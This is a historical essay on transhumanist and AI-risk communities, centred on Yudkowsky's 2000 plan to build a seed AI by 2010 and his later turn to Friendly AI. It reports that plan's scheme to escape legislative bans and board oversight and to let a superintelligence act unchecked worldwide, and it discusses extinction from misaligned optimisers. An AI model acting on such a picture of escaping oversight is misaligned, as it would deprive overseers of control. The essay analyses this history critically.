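# Utopian thinking and failure modes in transhumanist and AI-risk communities

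## The communities and the futures they hoped for

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and unaided human intelligence. It became an organised movement in California in the late 1980s and spread mostly by email. Some of its early members later founded the first organisations devoted to making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and others helped to start the academic study of human extinction. Their hopes were utopian in the fairly exact sense that a picture of a radically better future, which they believed was attainable, guided what they did. Several projects that grew out of these hopes ran late, closed or turned into something else. Critics have blamed the utopianism for these failures and for new dangers.

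### From a magazine to a research field

In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word as an opposite to entropy. The Extropy Institute followed in 1992, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), or in 1990, according to *Support our future*, the letter in which its last president, Natasha Vita-More, announced its closure. The institute ran conferences, but its mailing list probably mattered more. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, dates the list's opening to 1991. The Extropians, the libertarian-leaning transhumanists around the institute and the list, were most active in the 1990s.

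The list's regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. lukeprog adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public many ideas that first came up there. Yudkowsky became the best-known pessimist about AI, while Goertzel remains an optimist.

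Two branches grew out of this movement. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a home for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted academic respectability and some distance from earlier gatherings, which critics had called cultish. According to Bostrom, the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005. The Extropy Institute dissolved eight years after the association was founded, although Farman's encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022) presents the association as a result of that dissolution.

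The other branch, Yudkowsky's, focused more narrowly on the Singularity. In these communities the word means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can predict the future by ordinary means. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for people who wanted to work on the subject. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the Extropians list the new list's parent and praised its members' intelligence, but reported a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on practical matters, on "what to do now". That complaint is central to much of the later history, in which Yudkowsky tried to act on the future that the Extropians had mostly talked about.

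The SL4 list, short for Shock Level Four, began in February 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META* that a person's shock level depends on which future technologies they can consider without being startled, not just the ones they know about. In July of that year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which first planned to build a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a member dates the beginning of the whole later community to SL4's split from the Extropians list. The split was friendly, and SL4 used the Extropy Institute's server for its first live chat in February 2002. But in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and that he might moderate the chat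 as well.

The rationalist community came next, forming around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 on. Its members share an interest in errors of reasoning and, very often, in AI. Extropians were prominent in it from the start. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The exchange later filled most of a book of more than 700 pages.

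Meanwhile Bostrom brought a related concern, existential risk, into the universities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In a retrospective by a former transhumanist organiser (Gizmodo, 2022), Sandberg credits Bostrom with opening existential risk as a research direction and Yudkowsky with the thinking from which the AI safety community formed. The same article traces two research centres to Bostrom's work, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Sandberg was praising a colleague, since he worked at the Oxford institute, but his own move from the Extropians list to a post in Bostrom's field supports the point. He describes the old movements as mainly "intellectual salons", where people found questions they later took up professionally.

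Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time, shares many members with the rationalists. Longtermism also found most of its supporters there. It is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the chief one. *Extropia's Children Redux*, by the journalist Jon Evans (2023), traces effective altruism, rationalism, modern AI philosophy and cryptocurrencies back to the Extropians mailing list. The link is firm for SL4 and the Singularity Institute, since Yudkowsky was posting to the Extropians list before he started SL4 and co-founded the institute. It is weaker for effective altruism, which owes at least as much to philosophers such as Peter Singer, who argued for giving to the world's poor and had no part in the Extropians' conversations. A shared origin also doesn't show which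 of the Extropians' hopes the later groups kept.

### What the Extropians wanted

*The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), a statement that More revised every few years and posted to the list for newcomers, set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He asked for "an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" under the first. He supported research on ageing, and for those who might die before it succeeded he mentioned "biostasis". In practice this meant cryonics, the freezing of a body or head after death in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. Uploading, the transfer of a personality from the brain to a computer or some better body, was a more distant hope.

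Many of these hopes depended on molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that tiny machines called assemblers could build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. As Bostrom explains the idea, such machines could turn coal into diamond and sand into computers, remove tumours from healthy tissue, make space colonies affordable and repair the frozen dead. Cryonics had existed since the 1960s with no account of how the repair might work, and Drexler's assemblers supplied one. But if assemblers turned out to be impossible or very distant, the case for being frozen would be much weaker.

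Politics was part of Extropianism. More wrote that Extropians would resist "the institutionalized coercion of the State" when it stopped people from experimenting on themselves, and he wanted markets to replace what he called control by self-proclaimed experts. He listed democracy with feudalism and tribalism as arrangements that society was leaving behind.

*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), written for the *Observer* of London, gives an amused but fairly close account of a visit to the group. On a wet Sunday, a handful of members squeezed into a flat in Culver City to discuss the institute's finances. The institute had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on its mailing list, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. Its office was an upstairs room in his apartment. Members took hopeful new names (More was born Max O'Connor) and had their own handshake and greeting,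 "Upward and Outward!" One member, Jay Prime Positive, liked to finish the handshake with a leap towards the stars, but the ceiling was too low. He told McClellan that he expected to have several bodies and several copies of himself after uploading.

Others were more practical. Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films, had signed up for cryonics after a car crash. Romana Machado worked at Apple and shared a house with two other Extropians to raise one another's productivity. Her five steps against entropy were to look after the mind, look after the body, plan one's finances, learn self-defence and get a cryonics contract. The group's readers also discussed a new country built from old oil tankers, and More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution. The *Observer* called them a cult in the text above McClellan's article, but McClellan was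 less sure, and noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. On his evidence, these people gave up very little for their utopian vision in the mid-1990s and, apart from the cryonics contracts, made few decisions because of it that they could not easily reverse.

### Hope with and without a blueprint

Blueprint utopianism fixes the end state in advance and works backwards from it to a plan. People can also act on a hope that gives only a direction, expecting to revise their picture of the future as they go. Someone who pays for cryonics because life is good and more of it would be better has this second kind of hope. A group that specifies the last machine humanity will need, lists the stages on the way to it and names a year has a blueprint. Most real cases lie between the two, and the useful question is how much of what people did depended on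 their picture of the future being right.

More presented his vision as open-ended. In 1996 he called it "ever-evolving" and warned that his principles could not replace independent thinking. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, went further, replacing "Boundless Expansion" with "Perpetual Progress" and an "unlimited" lifespan with an "indefinite" one. In a later essay, Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he explained that the principles were never meant to specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies, and he has since argued explicitly against any static utopia. Pearce, the co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, came closer to a blueprint because he had a definite end state in mind, though nobody had an engineering plan for it. He wanted to abolish suffering in humans and animals by redesigning their nervous systems, so that differences between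 degrees of bliss would guide them as pleasure and pain do now.

The Extropians' dislike of plans has a historical reason. Bostrom argues that Nazi eugenics and Stalin's tyranny discredited the idea of creating a better world through "a centrally imposed vision", and that optimistic futurists after the war put their hopes in space travel, medicine and computers instead. Most of those technologies do avoid central planning, because many people develop them separately and for different purposes. A single superintelligence is a harder case, because if one machine is going to arrange the world, its designers must decide in advance what it should aim at. That would bring back the central design that technology was supposed to replace.

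### Four ways to stall

Projects that start from such hopes can stall in four ways. They may miss the date their founders set for the promised result, shut down, replace their original goal with another, or keep taking in members and money without getting any closer to the result. One organisation can do several of these in turn, and none of them shows by itself that the vision was at fault. Ordinary charities and laboratories also run late and shut down because money runs out, founders quarrel, or the science is harder than expected.

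In the spring of 2006 the Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close it, and Vita-More's letter called the mission "essentially completed". History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) described a libertarian organisation "declaring 'victory'", and *Chapter's End* (2006), on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, treated the vote as a formality after the fact. The board's claim had some basis. Vita-More listed the institute's goals as a philosophy of transhumanism, public debate about improving the human condition and a culture of activists, and the institute had produced some of each. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* cited the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's denunciation of transhumanism as the world's "most dangerous idea" as a sign of how far the idea had spread. But almost nothing hoped for in More's principles had been achieved, and nobody had an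 unlimited lifespan or an uploaded mind.

The closure was therefore a success by the institute's stated goals, although progress toward its members' hopes had stalled. Either way, the institute's vision may not be the reason it closed. The institute had been short of money in 1995, and by 2005 a rival with some 3,000 members was doing much the same work. Vita-More said the next step was to promote the proactionary principle, More's rule that people deciding whether to restrict a technology should weigh what would be lost by restricting it as well as the dangers of going ahead.

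### One premise behind the hope and the fear

The people with the highest hopes for AI and those with the greatest fears of it came from the same group of a few hundred correspondents. The statistician I. J. Good had already combined both expectations in a 1959 passage that lukeprog reprints. Good wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines, and the result would be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

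Good's reasoning underlies both the hopeful and the catastrophic predictions. In his account, machines improve machines until they far exceed us, and after that everything else people care about depends on what the machines do, which depends on their aims. Someone who expects good aims will conclude that superintelligence cures ageing, ends scarcity and settles the stars, while someone who expects bad or indifferent aims will conclude that everyone dies. Yudkowsky went from advocate to opponent because he changed his mind about whether anyone could get the aims right, but he kept most of his picture of the future.

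Some people hold both the hope and the fear, and see even caution as dangerous. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but recommended building them anyway, because he argued that a virus or an asteroid would otherwise wipe us out sooner or later. Goertzel argues similarly in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview published by Shapira. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Goertzel says that if people fail to make a beneficial AGI soon, the species "may meet an unpleasant end", and that if they succeed they can cure ageing, death and scarcity.

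Not every Extropian expected a Singularity. In his 1996 principles, More listed AI as one of many useful technologies and wrote only that "some of us" expect a Singularity. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists were still divided, with some expecting no sudden change from AI.

The division was visible on 9 January 2026, when More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online for an unmoderated discussion. The invitation, *AI and Human Change*, described them as "four longtime friends" and complained that the debate had narrowed to total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration. The surviving accounts lean to one side. The Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, argues directly against Yudkowsky on its page and accuses him of treating speculation as prediction. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) states openly that its writer belongs to the transhumanist camp.

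Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, because nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's systems. Mindplex reports that he now regards Friendly AI, his earlier name for a superintelligence designed to be reliably benevolent, as a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. In reply, More argued that ageing is killing every person now alive and that AGI could help to stop it, so forgoing AGI is also a deadly choice.

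Participants differed over how much a first mistake would matter. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, while others defended several layers of imperfect safeguards, each catching some of what the others miss. Their approach works only if people still have time to notice and correct an error after powerful AI exists, and the old premise was that they would not.

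## A plan of 2000 to build superintelligence by 2010

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as he could. On 1 January, when he was twenty, he sent the Extropians list a link to a long document explaining how to do it. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he signed off with "Welcome to the millennium," gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work began soon.

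*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is a nearly pure case of blueprint utopianism. Yudkowsky started from a seed AI, a program that is at first less capable than a human but redesigns itself until it surpasses human intelligence, and worked backwards to what someone would have to build first. He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, and that he intended to spend his life making this particular future real.

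### A deadline set by another technology

The plan was urgent because Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnology's military uses at top speed, keep the technology from everyone else and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that helped prevent nuclear war for forty years, and that nanotechnological weapons would have none of these limits. He thought that most people on Earth would probably die and that all life in the solar system might. This premise was nonetheless one of the least developed in the plan. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and that he had found no account of the stages through which nanotechnology would pass.

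To find the deadline, Yudkowsky compared the dates at which various technologies would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. Drexler had predicted in a 1995 magazine article that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. These were best guesses, and he did not explain how he had reached them.

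On these figures, the world would have nanotechnological weapons about ten years before it had AI, so Yudkowsky concluded that AI had to be developed at least ten years sooner. He thought nobody could close the thirty-year gap for uploading. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005, though he stated that 2010 was not the most likely date. He allowed that both nanotechnology and AI might develop more slowly, but thought it unsafe to assume there was time until 2020.

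A deadline reached this way is not evidence of how hard it is to build an AI. Yudkowsky did estimate the early steps separately, warning that all his development times were wild guesses. He expected his AI software to take at least four years to gain many users, and conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years before 2010 for everything else, including the superintelligence. He thought this should be enough, but he declined to schedule those years because any plan for them would need complete revision later.

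### From a programming language to the last program

The technical part of the plan had fourteen stages, beginning with a new programming language called Flare. Yudkowsky had about half a megabyte of private notes on Flare but had not yet written a publishable specification. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software advertised before it exists).

Much of what programmers know about a program, such as what a function is for or which values must never change, stays in their heads or in comments that the computer ignores. Flare would store programs and their data in XML, a format that labels each piece of information with a name, so that programmers or other programs could attach notes to any part of a program without disturbing the rest. In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute contrasted this with the older language LISP, which represents both programs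 and data as lists. An item's meaning in a list often depends on its position, so inserting something new can change the meaning of what follows, whereas in Flare it would depend on the item's name. The institute wanted programs to be easy for other programs to read and alter, because a seed AI would have to read and alter itself.

Alongside Flare, Yudkowsky planned an AI architecture called Aicore, made of modules for particular subjects. Each module would let the system represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a purpose, and invent designs that serve a goal. If a company wanted to analyse its cash flow, for example, its programmer would write a module for that subject, and Aicore's general modules for causes, goals and similarities would do the reasoning. The most important early subject was computer code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer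 to a blind painter who places one dot of colour at a time, because people have a part of the brain for seeing but none for programming. Aicore's module for code was meant to give it the sense that people lack.

Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced some original results in games and chip design. He considered it the only attempt anyone had made at an actual mind, so he found it "oddly comforting" that there was "no long history of failure to contend with". But AI had existed as a field for more than forty years, and many of its researchers had promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them. Yudkowsky left out this record by counting only Eurisko, which he regarded as a fair success.

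Yudkowsky thought no single project could afford to write a whole mind, so he proposed creating an industry that would do most of the work. The Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would release Flare and Aicore as open-source software that anyone could use and improve, like the operating system Linux. Businesses would adopt them because they made software cheaper to write. Companies would produce new modules for profit, and computers around the world would exchange the improvements they found. In time the system would be able to translate any program into any language and optimise its own code. A research team would then use the best version to build the seed AI, which Yudkowsky had named Elisson.

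For the last step he hoped to rent a supercomputer quietly for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. He expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then use a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser in the institute's basement to invent nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days. Tiny machines would multiply unnoticed across the Earth, disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The 150,000 deaths a day would end. Nanotechnology, the technology he was racing against, would therefore still arrive within days of the AI, but under the AI's control.

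Yudkowsky also planned for human interference. If legislators banned AI research, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue underground with anonymous programmers. He most feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve when the seed AI was ready, or insist on unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The engineers should therefore be free to take the code and leave. He considered the AI's goals an engineering question, so he did not want the institute's board, a vote of Singularitarians or even a vote of the whole planet to decide them. He distrusted such power in his own hands too. He asked for safeguards in the AI's goals, starting well before Elisson, but nobody else could have stopped the engineers if they had misunderstood their machine.

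### Brilliance on a budget

Yudkowsky estimated that three part-time volunteers could begin slowly with no money. A proper start would take about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. This would pay for one programmer on Flare and for Yudkowsky on Aicore. He thought the institute would definitely reach the Singularity with somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion, or more. He warned that even the number of zeros in these figures was a guess. More money would mainly speed up the work, since he believed a few dozen people could probably get there with unlimited time. But the plan had a deadline, and the start-up sum was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of what he thought would be enough.

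He gave sensible advice about organisation. He used "shoestring operation" to mean one that relies on willpower to make up for missing resources, so it burns people out and has nothing in reserve when something goes wrong. He considered a plan solid if it assumes half of what people can do, a shoestring if it assumes ninety per cent, and unworkable if it assumes a hundred per cent. Working sixteen hours a day did not impress him, and he thought a planner should arrange the work so that nobody has to be a hero.

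Yudkowsky made an exception for genius. The plan "assumes extraordinary brilliance" in places, he wrote, and "this can't be helped." He thought building a transhuman AI would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had once said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan projects. Yudkowsky hoped that he could be AI's Drexler, and that one Drexler and another 0.3 of a Manhattan project would now be enough. He thought an ordinary team could build the first version of Flare, but not even the first version of Aicore without help from somebody like him. He treated brilliance differently from effort because the planner chooses how much effort to demand, while the brilliance required depends on the problem. The distinction is fair, but the plan was still fragile, because money can't reliably buy brilliance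 and nearly all of it had to come from Yudkowsky, who expected to go part-time soon unless he found funding.

### The decision rule, worked through

In an appendix, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions, a skill he called navigation. For each action, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible future by its value and adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. In his example, Action 1 has a 50 per cent probability of leading to a Singularity and a 30 per cent probability of leading to nanotechnological war. For Action 2, the probabilities are 45 per cent and 20 per cent.

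He did not give the values, and without them the rule does not determine which action to take. If a Singularity is worth 1, a war −L, and anything else 0, then action 1 scores 0.50 − 0.30L and action 2 scores 0.45 − 0.20L. Action 2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of war by ten, so it scores higher only if L is greater than 0.5, that is, if war is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good.

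| Badness of war (L) | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Action 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Action 2 |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.15 | Action 2 |

A permanent loss is only as bad as the prospects it destroys, so L is not necessarily large, even though Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was not to destroy the planet or "lose permanently". Suppose that war is worth 0 because it ends all hope of a Singularity, and that in the remaining cases the world still has a chance q of reaching one later. Action 1 now scores 0.50 + 0.20q and action 2 scores 0.45 + 0.35q, so action 2 wins only if q is above one third. Yudkowsky believed that the world would destroy itself with nanotechnology if nobody intervened, which suggests a small q. On that view, the example favours action 1 despite its greater risk of war. Planners can therefore justify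 more dangerous plans as they become more certain that the world is doomed without them.

The percentages were only illustrations. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used the arithmetic for a real decision because rough relative sizes were enough, and that navigation is the wrong skill to use if the answer depends on small changes in the model. The answer in his own example does depend on a small change. With L at 1, raising action 1's chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent produces a tie, and nobody could have estimated such a chance to within five points.

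A larger gap is that neither action includes a bad Singularity as a possible outcome. Yudkowsky considered whether a mind that began as a human might be nicer than one that began as an AI, but he doubted that it made any difference. He also argued that humanity was in no position to be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity it got.

### Eight months, then Flare

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. They wrote on their tax form that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". On 1 September, eight months after publishing the plan, Yudkowsky declared large parts of it obsolete.

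In a note he added to the plan, Yudkowsky explained that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source methods, and that a private team would now build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The old strategy would be a fallback if the problem proved harder than he now expected. The revision is notable because he moved to an easier and cheaper route on the basis of a theory, without citing a working program or experiment.

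Flare survived the revision, and the institute did try to build it. Adrian Tymes had already objected in a 2001 email thread, *Making HAL Your Pal*, that the plan took Flare's solutions for granted, although without a specification nobody could tell how Flare would solve anything. Atkins replied that only the documents on the institute's own site were sure to be up to date. When the institute posted some preliminary material that July, the notice, *PROJ: Flare*, still described the language as a proposal.

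Flare formally launched at most a few weeks later, on 23 or 24 July 2001 depending on the time zone. In *Fwd: flare announcement* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky forwarded a message from Dmitriy Myshkin, who said he was "elated and honored" to lead the project. The Flare project listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture. He told KurzweilAI, for *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), that existing programming tools for AI were inadequate. The team was still designing the language and, according to the Singularity Institute's project overview, hoped to write its first line of code in late August.

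In *Goals of Flare*, which opens under the heading "Earth needs Flare", the Singularity Institute nevertheless expected programmers to solve problems in Flare that they could not realistically solve in any other language. But further down the same page, it estimated that 90 per cent of the work on self-improving AI, and perhaps 97 per cent, would be cognitive science, in which the choice of language matters very little.

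Two weeks after the launch, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) that Flare was necessary but would not determine the AI's structure. He listed what the AI would have to do first. Its parts should each work alone, then work together to produce a single thought the programmers had arranged in advance. After that, it should form a symbol for "three billiard balls", then one for "three", and eventually one for "number". He guessed that the AI could be taught noughts and crosses somewhere in the middle of this list. These goals are much more concrete than anything in the previous year's plan, and they show how far the institute still had to go with nine years left before the target date.

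The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. The Timelines Wiki timeline attributes this to technical challenges and changing priorities, but quotes nobody who worked on the language. Both reasons are plausible. Five people had set out to write a new language without a finished design, and its potential users already had plenty of other languages to choose from. Yudkowsky's decision late in 2002 that he was not ready to write an AI may also have contributed, since it would have removed the institute's reason for wanting Flare, but no participant's account confirms this.

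### A superintelligence that would find out what is right

Yudkowsky described that decision in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, in which he calls his earlier selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he reconstructs the argument that first convinced him that building a superintelligence must be right.

The argument begins with the question of whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility adds nothing to the expected value of any action and cannot affect which action is best. People may therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if they don't know what it is. Philosophers have failed to find the answer in 2,500 years, so the question is probably too hard for humans, and they need a superintelligence to answer it. Someone might object that the superintelligence could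 kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it would do so only if killing everyone were right or if nothing were right. In the first case nobody would have grounds for complaint, and in the second building the machine would not be wrong.

The step about zero values is sound as arithmetic. The mistake is the later assumption that any mind clever enough to discover what is right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky writes that he never stated this assumption because he didn't notice he was making it. It rules out the possibility that some outcomes really are good for people and that a superintelligence might understand this but pursue something else. Without that possibility, the argument seemed to cover every case and to show that more intelligence could only be an improvement.

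He gave up the belief in stages. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a "rearguard action against the truth". Each time someone pressed him, he conceded that a bad outcome was a little more probable, but he never said that he had been wrong, and he kept finding new justifications for the same plan. He first granted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, while still believing that an AI would be too smart for anyone to corrupt. Later he accepted that designers should think about Friendliness, but chiefly as a precaution. He reasoned that if only one of two designs was certain to be Friendly, it made sense to build that one.

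The main product of this middle period was *Creating Friendly AI: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, a long document that the institute released as a draft in April 2001 and in full that June. It covered how to build an AI whose goals would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. A year and a half after the plan, the institute had come to treat an AI's goals as a technical problem.

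His emails from that summer are stricter than his later summary of them. In the list of milestones from August 2001, Yudkowsky insisted that the structure of Friendliness must be complete before the AI began rewriting itself in machine code or showed real creativity about its own design. The work on Friendliness should be finished by the time of a "hard takeoff", when an AI improves itself past human level without much further help. He warned that a takeoff might begin earlier than expected, since he could not tell which of the abilities he meant to build were necessary for one. He took the precaution seriously, but he listed it as one task among others, expected to complete it along the way, and did not suggest that the project should stop if nobody knew how to do it.

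### The science-fiction story

In April 2002 Yudkowsky released a draft paper about how evolution had produced human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's AI design looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that human engineers probably couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He calls this an excuse in *My Naturalistic Awakening* and compares it to the idea that a flying machine must have feathers.

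The change came, to his embarrassment, from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In the story, a physical effect reached back through time and made a particular outcome happen, so that whatever had to come before the outcome happened too. The effect did not think and had not evolved. He was used to contrasting intelligence with natural selection, and this was a third thing that resembled both. All three push the future into a narrow range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

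This definition does not mention wisdom or wanting, so it does not imply that an intelligent machine will be good. In these terms, an AI has a model that predicts the outcomes of actions and a function that ranks those outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future with equal skill. No step requires the machine to evaluate whether the function is good. Yudkowsky later concluded that the goal system he designed in 1997 would have killed everyone for no purpose, to the extent that it was coherent enough to do anything. It would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would use.

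If a Singularity kills everyone with probability r, and this is as bad as the war, then in the plan's arithmetic a Singularity is worth (1 − r) − rL instead of 1. If extinction is as bad as success is good, so that L is 1, the expected value of a Singularity is zero when r is 50 per cent and negative above that. If extinction is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, making a Singularity more likely at the expense of an uneventful future does harm. The threat of nanotechnology could still justify gambling on a Singularity if the alternative were even worse, but the threat alone could no longer justify haste.

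Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion than this calculation requires. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that in late 2002 he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready to write code." This was hard because people who wanted to build AI respected code, or at least a promise to write it once someone had paid for it. He had earlier argued that if careful researchers slowed down, careless ones would win. He now thought this argument compared his project with its rivals and left out the problem itself. Even the best project could fail and kill everyone, however good its excuse for taking the risk.

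These essays are vivid, but there are reasons to read them with some caution. Yudkowsky wrote them about six years after the events to teach readers to reason better, and a sudden awakening makes a good lesson. He admits that he cannot stand to reread his old writing, that people who were present have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure of the order of events or even of the years. The plan and the emails confirm the broad outline, that he went from believing he could not be picky about the Singularity to demanding finished work on Friendliness. His own account is the only evidence for the story's role in the last step.

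Despite the word "folly", he still meant to build a superintelligence, but he now wanted to understand the problem first. In an April 2003 update, he was looking for an executive director and bright programmers, and planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. According to the Timelines Wiki timeline, the institute's official purpose remained the creation of a Friendly, self-improving AI until 2006. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as an answer to what such an AI should aim at. The institute's later research turned to mathematics.

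### Vision, youth and money

Yudkowsky himself plays down the role of the utopian vision. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he writes that neither technophilia nor science fiction could have led him astray if he had demanded more rigour of himself. He was good at refuting other people but never applied that skill to his own position. His age makes this easy to believe. He was 17 or 18 when he devised the argument about the meaning of life and 23 when he gave it up, and clever people of that age often hold grand theories too confidently.

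But the same essay explains why he relaxed his standards. He thought nanotechnological weapons were on the way and so many lives were at stake that he had to press on with the best concepts he had. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he goes further and blames his upbringing in technophilia for a belief that the future was indestructible. The two explanations fit together better than he allows. His error was a lack of rigour, and his picture of the future gave him a reason to think he could do without it. An overconfident young physicist with a bad theory usually has no comparable reason to hurry, and has older colleagues who can tell him he is wrong.

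Lack of money also held the plan back. The institute could not accept donations until it received its tax exemption in April 2001, and it depended on gifts from individuals. Its drive to match $100,000 in donations, the sum Yudkowsky had wanted to start with, ran in the winter of 2005–06. With more money he could have hired programmers, and Flare might have had a working version. But money would not have corrected the assumption about morality, and he might have paid people to build on it. The delay gave him time to change his mind before he had anything to run. In the 2008 essay he refuses to take comfort from this, because he had fully intended to build the superintelligence.

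The state of computing mattered too. Yudkowsky had allowed that the seed AI might be ready before adequate hardware existed, in which case the team would wait and try again. He had also rejected the idea that a mind might come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and expected to need a huge amount of brilliant, hand-written design. Large language models later got much further with fairly simple designs, trained using amounts of text and computing power that nobody had in 2000. A calmer and better-funded group with no utopian hopes would very probably have missed 2010 as well.

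Such a group would not have had the deadline, which came entirely from the forecast about nanotechnology. For years, Yudkowsky cited the deadline when anyone asked him to slow down. By 2010, nobody had built a superintelligence or nanotechnological weapons.

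## Nanotechnology, cryonics, anti-ageing research and cities at sea

The nanotechnology that Yudkowsky was racing against had a serious scientific argument behind it. Drexler had argued since the 1980s that no law of physics forbids machines that build things molecule by molecule, and living cells already contain such machines. But an engineer can learn very little from this kind of argument about what to build first, what it will cost or who will pay for it. Cryonics, anti-ageing research and seasteading (founding communities on the open ocean) began from similar arguments. The cold might preserve whatever matters in a brain, doctors might learn to repair an old body as mechanics repair an old car, and platforms can float. Supporters of all four projects had a fair case that their goal was possible, but they tended to treat making that case as most of the work. Usually, hardly anyone could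 afford the next step or wanted to buy it.

### Building with single molecules

Drexler set out his idea again in 2003, in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler defined assemblers as devices that guide chemical reactions "by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision". Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid and let heat knock them together. An assembler would instead carry one molecule to a chosen spot on another and let the two react there. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules would not meet anywhere else.

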